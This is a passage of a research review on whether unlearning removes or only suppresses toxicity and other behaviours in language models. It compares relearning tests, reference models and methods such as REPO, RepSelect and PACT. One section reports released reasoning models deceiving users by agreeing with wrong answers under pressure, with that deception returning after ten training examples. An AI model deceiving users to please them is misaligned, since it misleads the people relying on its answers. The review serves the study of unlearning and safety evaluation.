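Suppose the reference model must be trained on 500 toxic comments before half of its outputs are toxic, while the unlearned model needs only 20. The saving is $1 - 20/500 = 96\%$. Twenty examples are too few to teach the behaviour from scratch if a comparable model needs 500, so most of what produces it must have survived unlearning, which mostly suppressed it. The 96% measures the training saved, not the share of toxicity left in the weights.

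The criterion is most persuasive for open models, because anyone who has the weights can train them further. It also requires no theory of where the behaviour is stored. *Lost but not erased* (2026) used the same idea to look for traces of a lost language in speech models. It retrained models that had moved from one language to another on their first language, and counted the training steps they needed to reach a set accuracy. To locate the advantage left by the earlier training, it swapped groups of layers between models with different histories and repeated the relearning. A similar swap between an unlearned model and its reference could show which layers still speed up the return of toxicity.

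Measured relearning time depends on the accuracy at which researchers stop counting. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, notes that waiting until a model has regained all of its original accuracy can be misleading. The Anamnesis Index, one of the measures the survey describes, instead stops counting once the model is within a set margin of that accuracy.

Some of the saving may also have nothing to do with toxicity. A model that once trained on online comments has already learned their length, spelling and punctuation, which would help it relearn toxic ones. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) addresses this problem for facts by comparing a model that once learned the right answer to a question with one that learned a plausible wrong answer to the same question. Both had practised the question, but the first relearned the right answer faster in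 all three repetitions. For toxicity, the matching control would be a model trained on equally many harmless comments from the same forum.

Slow relearning doesn't prove removal either. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) studies networks that learned a set of rules for generating sequences, then trained on sequences generated without some of those rules. The longer this second stage lasted, the longer the networks took to relearn the missing rules. Relearning began to slow while a probe could still read the relevant information from the activations almost perfectly. At the lowest level of the rules, relearning took longer than learning from random weights, because the network first had to undo the suppression.

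A heavily suppressed model could therefore meet the recovery criterion while keeping all its toxic features. It could still fail the output criterion, for example by being toxic 3% of the time when the limit is 1%. It would also not be equivalent to the reference, since slower relearning distinguishes a model from the reference just as faster relearning does. Both differences appear in *UNO* (2025), a study of image generators, where every unlearned model relearned more slowly than the retrained one on handwritten digits and faster on celebrities' faces.

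### Which reference models exist

Two of the four criteria need a reference model, and what is available depends on where the toxicity came from.

| Source of toxicity | Reference model | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic fine-tuning | The released checkpoint | It has not seen the harmless examples either |
| Toxic fine-tuning | The released checkpoint, fine-tuned on the retain set alone | It keeps any toxicity from pretraining |
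| Pretraining | A model pretrained on filtered text and then aligned in the same way | It is expensive, and filters miss some toxic text |

For induced toxicity, repeating the fine-tuning on the retain set several times with different random seeds is practical. Researchers need these repeats to measure how much retrained models differ from each other.

For pretrained toxicity, the only adequate reference is a model pretrained on filtered data. The aligned version of a model can't serve as the reference for its base version, because it was pretrained on the same toxic text. Another developer's cleaner model also differs in its data, size and training. Liu and colleagues observe that retraining is the gold standard for small classifiers but is usually unavailable for large language models, which is one reason benchmarks such as TOFU use invented facts. O'Brien and colleagues did pretrain models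 on filtered data, but they studied dangerous biology. Li and colleagues varied the amount of toxic text in pretraining, but only for a much smaller model.

Even a model trained on filtered data is an imperfect reference for toxicity. Suppose 2% of a billion documents are toxic and the filter catches 95% of them. A million toxic documents would remain, and a model can probably learn abuse from far fewer. The filter would also remove harmless text that it misclassifies as abuse, such as writing in African American English, so the reference would differ from the original model in more than toxicity.

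Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) note in *What to Forget in Unlearning?* that most evaluations of unlearning start from a known forget set, but someone who wants a model to stop reproducing a song may not know which of the quotations and near-copies in the corpus taught it the words. When they chose the forget set by searching for matching words or exact passages, suppression was often weak. Searching would be harder still for abuse, which has no fixed text to match.

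### How a weak reference misleads

The choice of reference can reverse the result of a relearning test. The next table extends the constructed example with a released model that has been aligned but was pretrained on unfiltered data.

| Model | Toxic examples needed (constructed) |
|---|---|
| Pretrained on filtered text | 500 |
| Released and aligned | 25 |
| Made toxic, then unlearned | 20 |

The saving is only 20% against the released model, which shows that little of the induced toxicity is left. It is 96% against the filtered model, which shows that most of the toxicity from pretraining is still there. It would therefore be a mistake to report the 20% figure as evidence that the model can no longer easily become abusive.

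The opposite problem arises if a clean model also learns abuse quickly. This is likely for any fluent model, because insults use ordinary grammar and a small vocabulary. If the filtered model needed only 30 examples instead of 500, the unlearned model needing 20 would mean very little, because chance differences between training runs could account for the gap.

Image classifiers show how serious this problem can be. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reports results for an earlier relearning attack on ten classes of image. In retrained models that had never seen the forgotten class, the attack raised accuracy on it from zero to between 39% and 86%, with an average of about 70%. In models that had unlearned the class by fine-tuning, accuracy rose to between 33% and 92%, with an average of about 59%. The attack had mostly taught the class afresh, so the rise in the unlearned models is not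 good evidence that their unlearning was superficial.

Prompt-based attacks can give false alarms for the same reason. Ren and colleagues discuss soft token attacks, which adjust the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model until the model gives the desired answer. These attacks can make a model produce information it never learned. An attack on an unlearned model is therefore informative only if the same attack works less well on the reference model.

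A model with random weights is also a bad reference, for the opposite reason. It would have to learn English before it could produce toxic text, so every unlearned language model would relearn toxicity faster and appear to have kept it.

Researchers can make the test more sensitive by relearning on harmless text instead of toxic text. A clean model can't learn abuse from such text, so it should stay clean however fluent it is. If the unlearned model becomes toxic again, the toxicity must have come from its weights. An ordinary aligned model can't serve as the clean reference, because Hawkins and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data makes such models more toxic as well.

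### Tendency and capability

"The behaviour" could mean a tendency, which is what a model is likely to do unasked, or a capability, which is what it can do at all. Whether a model meets a criterion for removal can depend on which of the two is meant.

A language model needs toxic language for ordinary work, such as moderating a forum or translating a threatening letter for the police. Recognising abuse and writing it are also hard to separate in principle. By Bayes' rule,

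$$p(\text{text} \mid \text{toxic}) = \frac{p(\text{toxic} \mid \text{text})\; p(\text{text})}{p(\text{toxic})}$$

A language model provides $p(\text{text})$, and a toxicity classifier provides $p(\text{toxic} \mid \text{text})$. Anyone who has both can produce toxic text by sampling repeatedly and keeping whatever the classifier flags. If a model writes abuse once in 1,000 outputs and can reliably recognise it, this takes about 1,000 samples to get one abusive output. A model that was unable to write abuse would have to be bad at recognising it or give it almost no probability in any context. In the second case, the model also couldn't translate or quote abuse.

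Barez and colleagues see a similar conflict in safety more widely. A model that no longer understands security flaws in detail may fail to notice and avoid them, so robust safeguards may depend on some of the knowledge that developers want to delete. They also warn that removing the ability to generate harmful content could damage a model's understanding of context and nuance in harmless subjects.

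They rank targets by how easily a developer can trace them to training data. Individual examples are the easiest, followed by knowledge spread over many documents, knowledge that is harmful only in some contexts, and finally capabilities that arise from combining basic skills. This ranking is part of why they consider values and behaviours worse targets for unlearning than data. Abusive language fits the context-dependent category, since a sentence used to attack someone can also be quoted as evidence of the attack. However, they distinguish knowledge from capability, and don't discuss whether a model could lose the disposition to write abuse but keep the ability.

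A model should arguably be unable to produce harmful text, not just unlikely to, because a capability left in the weights may become a tendency again after further training, and someone could use it to automate harassment. This argument is strong for instructions on making a weapon, because few people have the knowledge and a single use could be disastrous. It is much weaker for insults, which almost anyone can write. Most of the harm that detoxification tries to prevent comes from abusive output that people never asked for. For toxicity, removing the tendency therefore seems a better goal than removing the capability, provided that the tendency doesn't return when users adapt the model to other tasks.

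That goal changes how each criterion applies. For the output criterion, the toxicity test should include prompts that tend to provoke abuse, while requests to translate or classify toxic text belong in the test of what the model should keep. Liu and colleagues draw a related distinction between prompts inside and outside the scope of unlearning, though their out-of-scope examples are harmless questions and conversation. For the internal criterion, the model can still have a feature that represents an insult, and the concern is whatever makes it answer an ordinary prompt with abuse.

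The reference model has to change as well. A model pretrained on filtered data lacks both the vocabulary of abuse and the habit of using it, which makes it the right comparison for a lost capability but too strict for a lost tendency. A better reference for the tendency would be a model whose training data included abusive language only in text that defines, reports or condemns it. In the constructed example, such a model might need 100 toxic examples to learn the behaviour, compared with 500 for a model trained without the words. The unlearned model needs only 20. Of the 480 fewer examples it needs than the filtered model, 400 would be due to its vocabulary and 80 to the habit. It would still need 80% fewer examples than the better reference, so most of the habit would have survived.

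### Whether suppression is enough

Ren and colleagues think suppression may be enough in many deployments, as long as the model no longer reproduces the unwanted material under expected conditions of use. They say developers can prefer it to removal where it meets their needs. But they expect data protection law to demand stronger guarantees in some cases, and they want removal to remain a central aim of research. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) likewise warns that treating removal and suppression as interchangeable causes confusion about what unlearning can do for legal compliance.

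The survey by Ren and colleagues sorts methods by what their designers intended. It classes gradient ascent and the subtraction of task vectors as attempts at removal, and RMU and pruning as suppression. Intent is a poor guide to results, as Ren and colleagues partly acknowledge when they conclude that gradient ascent in fact suppresses. Their formal definition doesn't separate removal from suppression either. It requires only that outputs be as close as possible to those of a retrained model, so a model that still had the behaviour but hid it perfectly would satisfy it.

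They also argue that low-rank adaptation can't erase knowledge because it leaves the original weights frozen. This objection is fair when the toxicity is in those weights and the correction is a separate module that anyone can delete. It doesn't hold when low-rank fine-tuning added the toxicity, because a second low-rank change can cancel the first.

Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, distinguish three levels of unlearning rather than just suppression and removal. In behavioural suppression, the model stops producing the unwanted output under standard prompts. In representation-level attenuation, the internal traces are weaker but partly recoverable. In true forgetting, the model behaves like one trained from scratch without the data it was meant to forget, and has no internal trace of that data. They report that none of the methods they reviewed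 achieves true forgetting.

In their account, the level a developer needs depends on the threat. Suppression is enough to stop ordinary users from extracting copyrighted text. Personal data requires attenuation, while hazardous knowledge and backdoors require true forgetting. Their classification doesn't cover abusive language.

For toxicity, the conditions of use matter more than the type of content. Suppression can protect the users of a chatbot whose operator controls the weights and the prompts. But fine-tuning is an expected use of an open model, so a model that turns abusive after training on harmless customer-service data fails even by the standard that Ren and colleagues propose. Shankar and colleagues treat open-source deployments mainly as partial access, in which an attacker knows the model's design, but by their own definitions anyone who downloads the weights has full access.

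True forgetting would also protect less against deliberate misuse for toxic behaviour than it does for hazardous knowledge. Shankar and colleagues argue that it holds even against attackers with full access, because nothing is left to recover. But a modest amount of toxic text may be enough to teach a model abusive behaviour from scratch, and base models that never had safety training are free to download. Going beyond suppression would most help developers who adapt a model for a harmless purpose and don't expect it to start insulting their customers.

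## What tests of removal have found

Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing to a full removal test for toxicity in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-based Preference Optimization*. They built a method meant to erase toxicity from a model's activations, then trained the detoxified models further to see how much toxicity returned. Other researchers have run similar tests on a harmful tendency, on deception and on facts, some with controls that the toxicity test lacks.

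### Making toxic and harmless text look alike

The method, REPO, uses the pairs of harmless and toxic continuations that Lee and colleagues built for their DPO experiment. The first part of the loss, the retain term, keeps the model's predictions on harmless text close to those of the frozen original:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{s_r}\left[\frac{1}{|s_r|}\sum_t \text{KL}\left(\pi_0^t \,\|\, \pi_\theta^t\right)\right]$$

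Here $s_r$ is a prompt with its harmless continuation, $|s_r|$ is its length in tokens, and $\pi_0^t$ and $\pi_\theta^t$ are the next-token probabilities of the original and trained models at position $t$.

The second part relies on a discriminator, a small network that reads the last layer's activation for one token at a time and estimates the probability $q_t$ that the token belongs to a toxic text. With $d = 1$ for toxic texts and $d = 0$ for harmless ones, its loss is

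$$\mathcal{L}_D = -\mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_t \big(d\log q_t + (1-d)\log(1-q_t)\big)\right]$$

The discriminator is trained to lower this loss and the language model to raise it, so the language model minimises $\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} - (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_D$. If the discriminator can do no better than chance, $q_t$ is 0.5 and its loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$.

A gradient reversal layer between the language model and the discriminator lets both be trained in a single step. It passes activations forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by $-1$ during the backward pass. The same error signal therefore improves the discriminator and makes the language model's activations harder to classify.

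If a model's last-layer activation is the same after an insult as after a harmless phrase, its next-token probabilities are also the same, because a linear calculation turns that activation into next-token scores. The insult then no longer makes further abuse more likely. Removing the difference between the activations completely might make the model worse at moderating a forum, which requires telling abuse from harmless text. Gemma-2B scored 41.8% on MMLU before REPO and 42.2% after, but Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues report no test of whether it could still recognise or quote abuse.

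On the toxic half of the training dataset, GPT-2 Small had an average Perspective score of 0.282 before unlearning. RMU lowered it to 0.153, DPO to 0.151, NPO to 0.139 and REPO to 0.096. On the challenging subset of RealToxicityPrompts, the score fell from 0.51 to 0.24 with NPO and 0.21 with REPO. Elsewhere in the paper, REPO's score on that subset is 0.19. The 0.03 difference between NPO and REPO is therefore only slightly larger than the 0.02 difference between REPO's two reported scores.

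RMU broke the model on toxic prompts, although its score looks as good as DPO's. Perplexity on toxic text rose from about 18 to 2,080, compared with 71 for REPO. High perplexity alone would be ambiguous, because a model that has unlearned abuse should assign a low probability to abusive text. But RMU's replies to toxic prompts were also largely unintelligible, which points to breakdown rather than removal of the harmful behaviour.

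REPO makes progress on the output criterion, but its average score of about 0.2 on provocative prompts is still far from zero. The evidence on the internal criterion is mixed. REPO changed the activations of toxic neurons much more than DPO or NPO did, but the key and value vectors of those neurons still had a cosine similarity close to 1 with the originals, much as Lee and colleagues found after DPO.

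The choice of discriminator is another reason for doubt. GPT-2 Small's score on the challenging subset fell to 0.19 with the usual two-layer discriminator, but only to 0.24 with a linear one. The activations probably contained information about toxicity that the linear classifier didn't detect, and a larger network might detect more. A new probe trained on the finished model could check this, but Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues don't report one.

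### Ten toxic examples

To test relearning, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues trained each unlearned model for three passes on either ten toxic examples from the forget set or harmless examples from the retain set (1,000 according to the main text, 100 according to the appendix). The table shows average Perspective scores on the challenging prompts. The original GPT-2 Medium scored 0.513 and the original Gemma-2B scored 0.486.

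| Model and method | After unlearning | After ten toxic examples | After harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, REPO | 0.206 | 0.294 | 0.207 |
| GPT-2 Medium, DPO | 0.224 | 0.357 | 0.237 |
| GPT-2 Medium, NPO | 0.230 | 0.377 | 0.245 |
| GPT-2 Medium, RMU | 0.363 | 0.463 | 0.362 |
| GPT-2 Medium, circuit breaking | 0.332 | 0.678 | 0.314 |
| Gemma-2B, REPO | 0.215 | 0.257 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2B, DPO | 0.244 | 0.304 | 0.304 |
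| Gemma-2B, NPO | 0.439 | 0.461 | 0.453 |
| Gemma-2B, RMU | 0.356 | 0.579 | 0.344 |
| Gemma-2B, circuit breaking | 0.412 | 0.402 | 0.421 |

REPO's reduction in toxicity was the hardest to undo. In GPT-2 Medium, ten toxic examples undid 29% of it, compared with 46% for DPO and 52% for NPO. In Gemma-2B, ten examples undid 15% of the reduction for REPO and 25% for DPO. The GPT-2 Small results appear only as a chart, in which REPO keeps its advantage over DPO and NPO with up to 50 toxic examples.

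But the test was mild, because three passes over ten examples allow at most 30 updates. More than half of the reduction in toxicity remained even with DPO, which Lee and colleagues describe as bypassing toxicity.

Two scores in the table are higher than those of the original models. GPT-2 Medium scored 0.678 after circuit breaking and training on ten toxic examples, compared with 0.513 originally. The examples must therefore have taught the model some new toxicity as well as restoring the old. Separating these effects would require training the original model, and ideally one that had never learned toxicity, on the same ten examples. The researchers report neither comparison, so the test can rank the methods but can't establish that any of them meets the recovery criterion.

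Training on harmless examples changed almost nothing, except in Gemma-2B with DPO. In that case, harmless and toxic examples produced scores identical to three decimals, both on these prompts and on those from the training dataset. This match may be a copying error. The harmless examples came from the retain set, which the unlearning methods had already used in training, so they are a much weaker test than an unfamiliar dataset such as Dolly. Training on Dolly made aligned models considerably more toxic in the experiment by Hawkins and colleagues.

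REPO appears to have left some toxicity in GPT-2 Medium's weights. When the researchers counteracted the effect of unlearning on the activations during generation, without any training, its toxicity score rose from 0.206 to 0.308. The same intervention barely affected Gemma-2B, whose score rose from 0.215 to 0.217.

### A harmful tendency that needs no expertise

In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) offer an explanation for why relearning often works so quickly. They looked for the directions along which a model's activations vary most on the forget set. In Llama-3.1-8B, with biology as the target, the strongest of these directions mostly represented common words and broad topics. The top 50 also accounted for 36% of the variation on harmless text.

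When Sondej and colleagues simulated relearning, 34% of the weight change within the directions they analysed fell in those top 50. For existing unlearning methods, the share was 33% to 41%. These methods therefore damage what the model needs for ordinary text, and further training on similar material repairs that damage first.

RepSelect keeps the unlearning update away from the strongest directions. Let $v_1, \dots, v_k$ be the top $k$ directions in the forget set's gradient and $\lambda_1 \geq \dots \geq \lambda_k$ their strengths. The method replaces a vector $a$ in the update with

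$$a' = a - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(1-\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_i}\right)\langle a, v_i\rangle\, v_i$$

The component along a direction ten times as strong as the weakest of the top $k$ shrinks to a tenth of its size, and components outside the top $k$ stay the same. With the default of 512 directions, only about 6% of RepSelect's change fell in the top 50.

One of the five test datasets targets a model's tendency to encourage or condone animal abuse. Sondej and colleagues chose this tendency because it requires no special knowledge or skill, so a method can't succeed just by deleting expertise. They used 371 examples each for unlearning and relearning, and 128 for evaluation. Each harmful example also had a harmless counterpart with as few changes as possible, such as "nurture" in place of "torture". Like toxicity, this is a tendency that almost any fluent model could express, although it involves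 harmful advice rather than insults.

The unmodified models seldom showed this tendency, the same problem that leads detoxification researchers to start with toxic models. Sondej and colleagues first trained a temporary low-rank module on the harmful answers to bring the tendency out. They computed the unlearning update with the module in place, discarded the module, and applied the update to the original weights. Without this step, the improvement was 14% to 66% smaller on the animal-abuse data and two other datasets. Harmful fine-tuning can therefore help locate a behaviour already in the model, even if the researcher does not aim to unlearn the fine-tuning itself.

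To compare RepSelect fairly with older methods, the researchers stopped each one once the model's predictions on Wikipedia text had changed by a fixed amount. They then retrained the model for up to ten passes and recorded the highest probability per token that it gave to the held-out harmful answers. Before retraining, the older methods reduced this probability in Llama-3.1-8B about as much as RepSelect did, but retraining completely reversed their effect. With RepSelect, retraining raised the probability from 0.128 to 0.178, about 13% below that of the original model after the same retraining.

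The original model is a useful control because it shows what the relearning data would do without any unlearning. RepSelect clearly did better than the other methods when compared with this control, but most of the tendency came back. RepSelect fails the recovery criterion unless a model that never learned the tendency would pick it up almost as fast, which nobody tested.

Reducing each token's probability by 13% cuts the probability of one exact 50-token answer to $0.87^{50} \approx 0.1\%$ of its former value. Sondej and colleagues argue from this that the reduction is larger than it sounds. However, the share of harmful answers could fall far less, since a harmful answer in different words does just as much harm.

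They also tuned every method to minimise the score after relearning and reported the average of the ten best of 30 attempts. This makes all the scores look better than those of a typical attempt, but RepSelect still led when they used the median instead.

The ranking of methods changed when the attack put five harmful examples in the prompt instead of retraining the model. Under this attack, the original Llama gave harmful answers a probability of 0.200. RepSelect reduced this to 0.013, plain gradient ascent with a retain term to 0.020, and NPO to 0.145. Gradient ascent can come close to RepSelect on a prompt-based test even though retraining can undo its whole effect.

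### Deception that returns in ten steps

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, studied two released 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, QwQ-32B and a version of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its R1 model. The models often gave the right answer to a neutral question, but with a system prompt to please the user, they often agreed with the user's wrong answer instead. Tang and Khanna counted this as deception and wanted to remove it without removing the correct answer from the model, much as a detoxified model should stop producing abuse but keep the vocabulary.

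They collected questions on which a model's answer changed in this way and trained the model on its own honest answers, so that it would give them even under pressure. Their final method, PACT, also trains the model to begin its reasoning by acknowledging the pressure and deciding not to follow it, and includes legitimate uses of the system prompt in the retain set. After auditing the answers, they reported that QwQ's deception rate fell from 66.6% before unlearning to 1.0% after, and the DeepSeek model's fell from 50.4% to 2.5%.

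The relearning test used ten training steps with one deceptive example each. The table gives the share of held-out questions on which an automatic check flagged at least one of three sampled answers as deceptive.

| Model | Original | After PACT | After ten examples from the forget set | After ten unseen examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 2.9% | 59.3% | 71.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.1% | 6.8% | 78.6% | 77.7% |

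PACT clearly meets the output criterion for this kind of pressure, but training on ten examples reversed nearly all of its effect. Tang and Khanna also trained the original models on ten such examples and looked only at questions the models had previously answered honestly. QwQ became deceptive on 44% of these questions and the DeepSeek model on 31%. The old deception returned much more readily than new deception appeared, so some of it had probably survived in the weights. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because a model's answers are likely to be harder to corrupt on questions where it had already resisted the pressure.

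Probes of the activations showed that the models still detected the pressure. Unlearning seemed to have added an opposing shift in the late layers, which a few steps could cancel. PACT therefore appears to fail the internal criterion as well as the recovery criterion.

Ordinary training did not reverse the change in the versions Tang and Khanna tested, which used an earlier form of the method that did not include the acknowledgement of pressure. After 100 steps on harmless examples, deception was still at 2.2% for QwQ and 5.8% for the DeepSeek model. But the examples were the models' own honest answers to related questions, which probably reinforced the unlearning. Customer-service data or a general instruction dataset would be a harder test.

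As a side effect, the earlier form also taught the models to ignore the system prompt in general. QwQ kept only two of 30 harmless secrets it had been asked to keep, compared with 27 before, although its scores on standard benchmarks of mathematics and general knowledge did not fall. With PACT, it kept 28. A detoxified model could have a similar fault, such as refusing to quote a hostile letter, while its MMLU score stayed the same.

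A behaviour can persist in a form that the test for it misses. NPO reduced QwQ's audited deception rate to 2.5%, but in 20 of 25 flagged answers that Tang and Khanna checked, the model still flattered the user and had dropped only the false claim. A detoxified model could similarly stop swearing but remain contemptuous, and Perspective often misses contempt expressed without swearing.

Tang and Khanna made the earlier form more resistant to relearning by simulating it during training. After training on ten examples from the forget set, the deception rate was only 4.0% for QwQ and 10.7% for the DeepSeek model. However, the protection failed for QwQ at 25 examples, and both models followed legitimate system prompts less reliably than before. Nobody has yet combined this protection with PACT's better treatment of context.

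### Facts recovered from other facts

When the target is a tendency such as deception, no split between relearning and evaluation examples can show whether the model kept the behaviour or learned it again, because training on even ten deceptive answers may teach it to deceive in general. Facts don't have this problem if they are independent of each other, since training on some doesn't teach the rest.

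Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used this property. They unlearned a set of unrelated facts, retrained the model on some of them, and tested it on the rest. As Roger explains in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, the retraining should make the model try to answer again, but it can't supply facts that are no longer in the weights. The measure is

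$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

with both accuracies taken on the facts left out of the retraining. For information from pretraining, the rate was above 88% in every test, so most of it had been hidden rather than removed. A complete loss would not bring the rate to zero. If the original scored 60% on questions with four options, a model that had lost everything and guessed would score 25%, which is a recovery rate of 42%.

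Deeb and Roger tested whether the facts had survived only because unlearning was limited to protect the model's other abilities. They made unlearning stronger until accuracy on the questions the model was meant to retain had fallen to 25%, and the unlearned facts still came back after retraining. A method can therefore badly damage a model without removing its target, which is also a reason not to take RMU's gibberish as a sign of lost toxicity.

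They also tested random pairs of names and birthdays that the model had learned by fine-tuning. The first version of this dataset gave some names more than one birthday. After they corrected this, retraining no longer recovered the unlearned birthdays, so unlearning seems to have removed them from the weights. The test therefore gave opposite results for fine-tuned and pretrained facts, which is close to what critics of toxic starting models would predict. Sondej and colleagues avoided benchmarks with fine-tuned facts partly for this reason.

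An experiment on image classifiers comes closer to the full recovery criterion because it includes a model that was never trained on the forgotten data. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, retrained unlearned classifiers on only the retain set, which contains none of the forgotten images. Accuracy on the forgotten images rose from around 50% to nearly 100%. A classifier trained from scratch without those images stayed at 50% after the same retraining, so the extra accuracy must have come from information the unlearned models still stored.

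### Resistance to relearning and resistance to learning

A model can also score low after relearning because it has become bad at learning anything. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Not All Change Is Damage*, using models they had made to forget facts and then protected against relearning.

Such protection simulates a relearning update $\Delta$ and trains the model so that the facts stay forgotten after it. To limit side effects, the training also keeps the model's predictions on other text close to those of a frozen copy. If $\Delta$ is applied only to the model, the training penalises every change that $\Delta$ causes, including useful ones. Li, Tao and colleagues apply $\Delta$ to the copy as well, so that only changes caused by the protection are penalised.

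The table gives results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on TOFU's invented biographies. Recovery is how much the model's answers overlap with the forgotten ones after retraining on a tenth of the forget set. New-task accuracy is the score on news classification after training on that task. Without unlearning, the model scored 86.7% after the same training.

| Treatment | Recovery | New-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
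| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 45.4 | 82.0% |
| Protected, copy not updated | 23.9 | 78.9% |
| Protected, copy updated | 25.0 | 85.2% |
| Strongly protected, copy not updated | 9.7 | 74.4% |
| Strongly protected, copy updated | 11.3 | 84.6% |

The version with the fixed copy looks slightly better on recovery alone at both strengths, but its accuracy on new tasks suggests that part of this apparent resistance comes from a general difficulty in learning. Li, Tao and colleagues chose their final models using a separate sample of the news data, which may have favoured their method on this task. On three tasks not used in that choice, the improvement over unprotected gradient ascent was only about one percentage point.

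Their results also qualify the finding that unlearning can remove fine-tuned facts, because how deeply it removes them seems to depend on the method. In Qwen3-4B, RMU reduced the overlap with TOFU answers from 92.2 to 14.6, but retraining on a tenth of the forget set raised it to 89.1. With NPO, the overlap was 19.0 before retraining and 18.8 after. A researcher therefore can't assume that a toxic starting model will be easy to repair.

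None of these comparisons includes a model that never learned the biographies, so they don't establish equivalence or full recovery. They do suggest a control that the toxicity experiments lack, which is to train every detoxified model on something unrelated, with the same number of examples. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues report MMLU accuracy after REPO but no test of how well the models learn a new task. The smaller rise in toxicity when REPO models are trained on ten toxic examples could therefore be due to erased toxicity, slower learning or both. The control would help to tell these apart.

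### One output or a thousand

All these tests depend on how the researcher samples from the model. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) compares the usual single output, generated by always choosing the most likely token, with up to 1,024 random samples for the same prompt.

They treat each sample as a draw that either does or doesn't contain the unwanted content. If $S$ of $n$ samples contain it, an upper limit on its true probability for that prompt, with confidence $1-\alpha$, is the $(1-\alpha)$ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters $S+1$ and $n-S$. When no sample contains it, the limit simplifies to

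$$p \leq 1-\alpha^{1/n}$$

At 95% confidence, one clean sample shows only that the probability of a harmful output is below 95%. Twenty-five clean samples lower the limit to 11%, and 1,024 lower it to 0.3%. The most likely output gives even less information than one random sample, because it can be clean every time even when nearly half of random samples are harmful.

Scholten and colleagues applied this to a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The knowledge seemed to be gone when they checked single outputs, but random samples still contained correct answers. For 38% of the questions, the upper limit on the probability of a leak was above 10%. The true probability may have been lower for many of these questions, but the model had clearly failed a strict version of the output criterion.

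The same bias appeared with 100 harmful requests to Phi-1.5, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, where random samples had higher average harm scores than single outputs. The paper calls these scores toxicity, but they measure compliance with harmful requests, not abusive language.

How replies are sampled can also distort a relearning test. Suppose that after detoxification a model has a 49% chance of giving an insult and a 51% chance of giving a neutral reply. A test that always takes the most likely reply finds no toxicity. If a few training steps raise the chance of an insult to 51%, the same test finds toxicity every time, although the model has hardly changed. A test that draws many random samples would show a rise from 49% to 51%, and would have shown before those training steps that detoxification had achieved little.

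To reduce leaks, Scholten and colleagues add a training term that makes the model's output less varied on questions about what it is meant to forget, and they set the temperature to zero whenever the model is confident. Both steps make unwanted samples rarer, which helps the model meet the output criterion, but neither is evidence of removal. Anyone who has the weights can also choose a different temperature.

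### Aligned models

None of these experiments takes an aligned open model, detoxifies it further and then tests whether the toxicity returns. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues excluded aligned versions of their models because they wanted to detoxify raw pretrained ones. They suggest that REPO could also work on top of RLHF, but they didn't try the combination.

The tests on other behaviours only partly fill the gap. Sondej and colleagues say that their setup involves no refusal training, and one of the models in the animal-abuse experiment is listed as Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's name for its base model. Li, Tao and colleagues used an aligned Llama model, but made it forget facts. Tang and Khanna ran the closest test. They changed a tendency in released instruction-following models, and it returned after ten examples. Toxicity in an aligned model might return as easily, but the test would need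 an extra control, because the same ten examples could also undo the developer's safety training.
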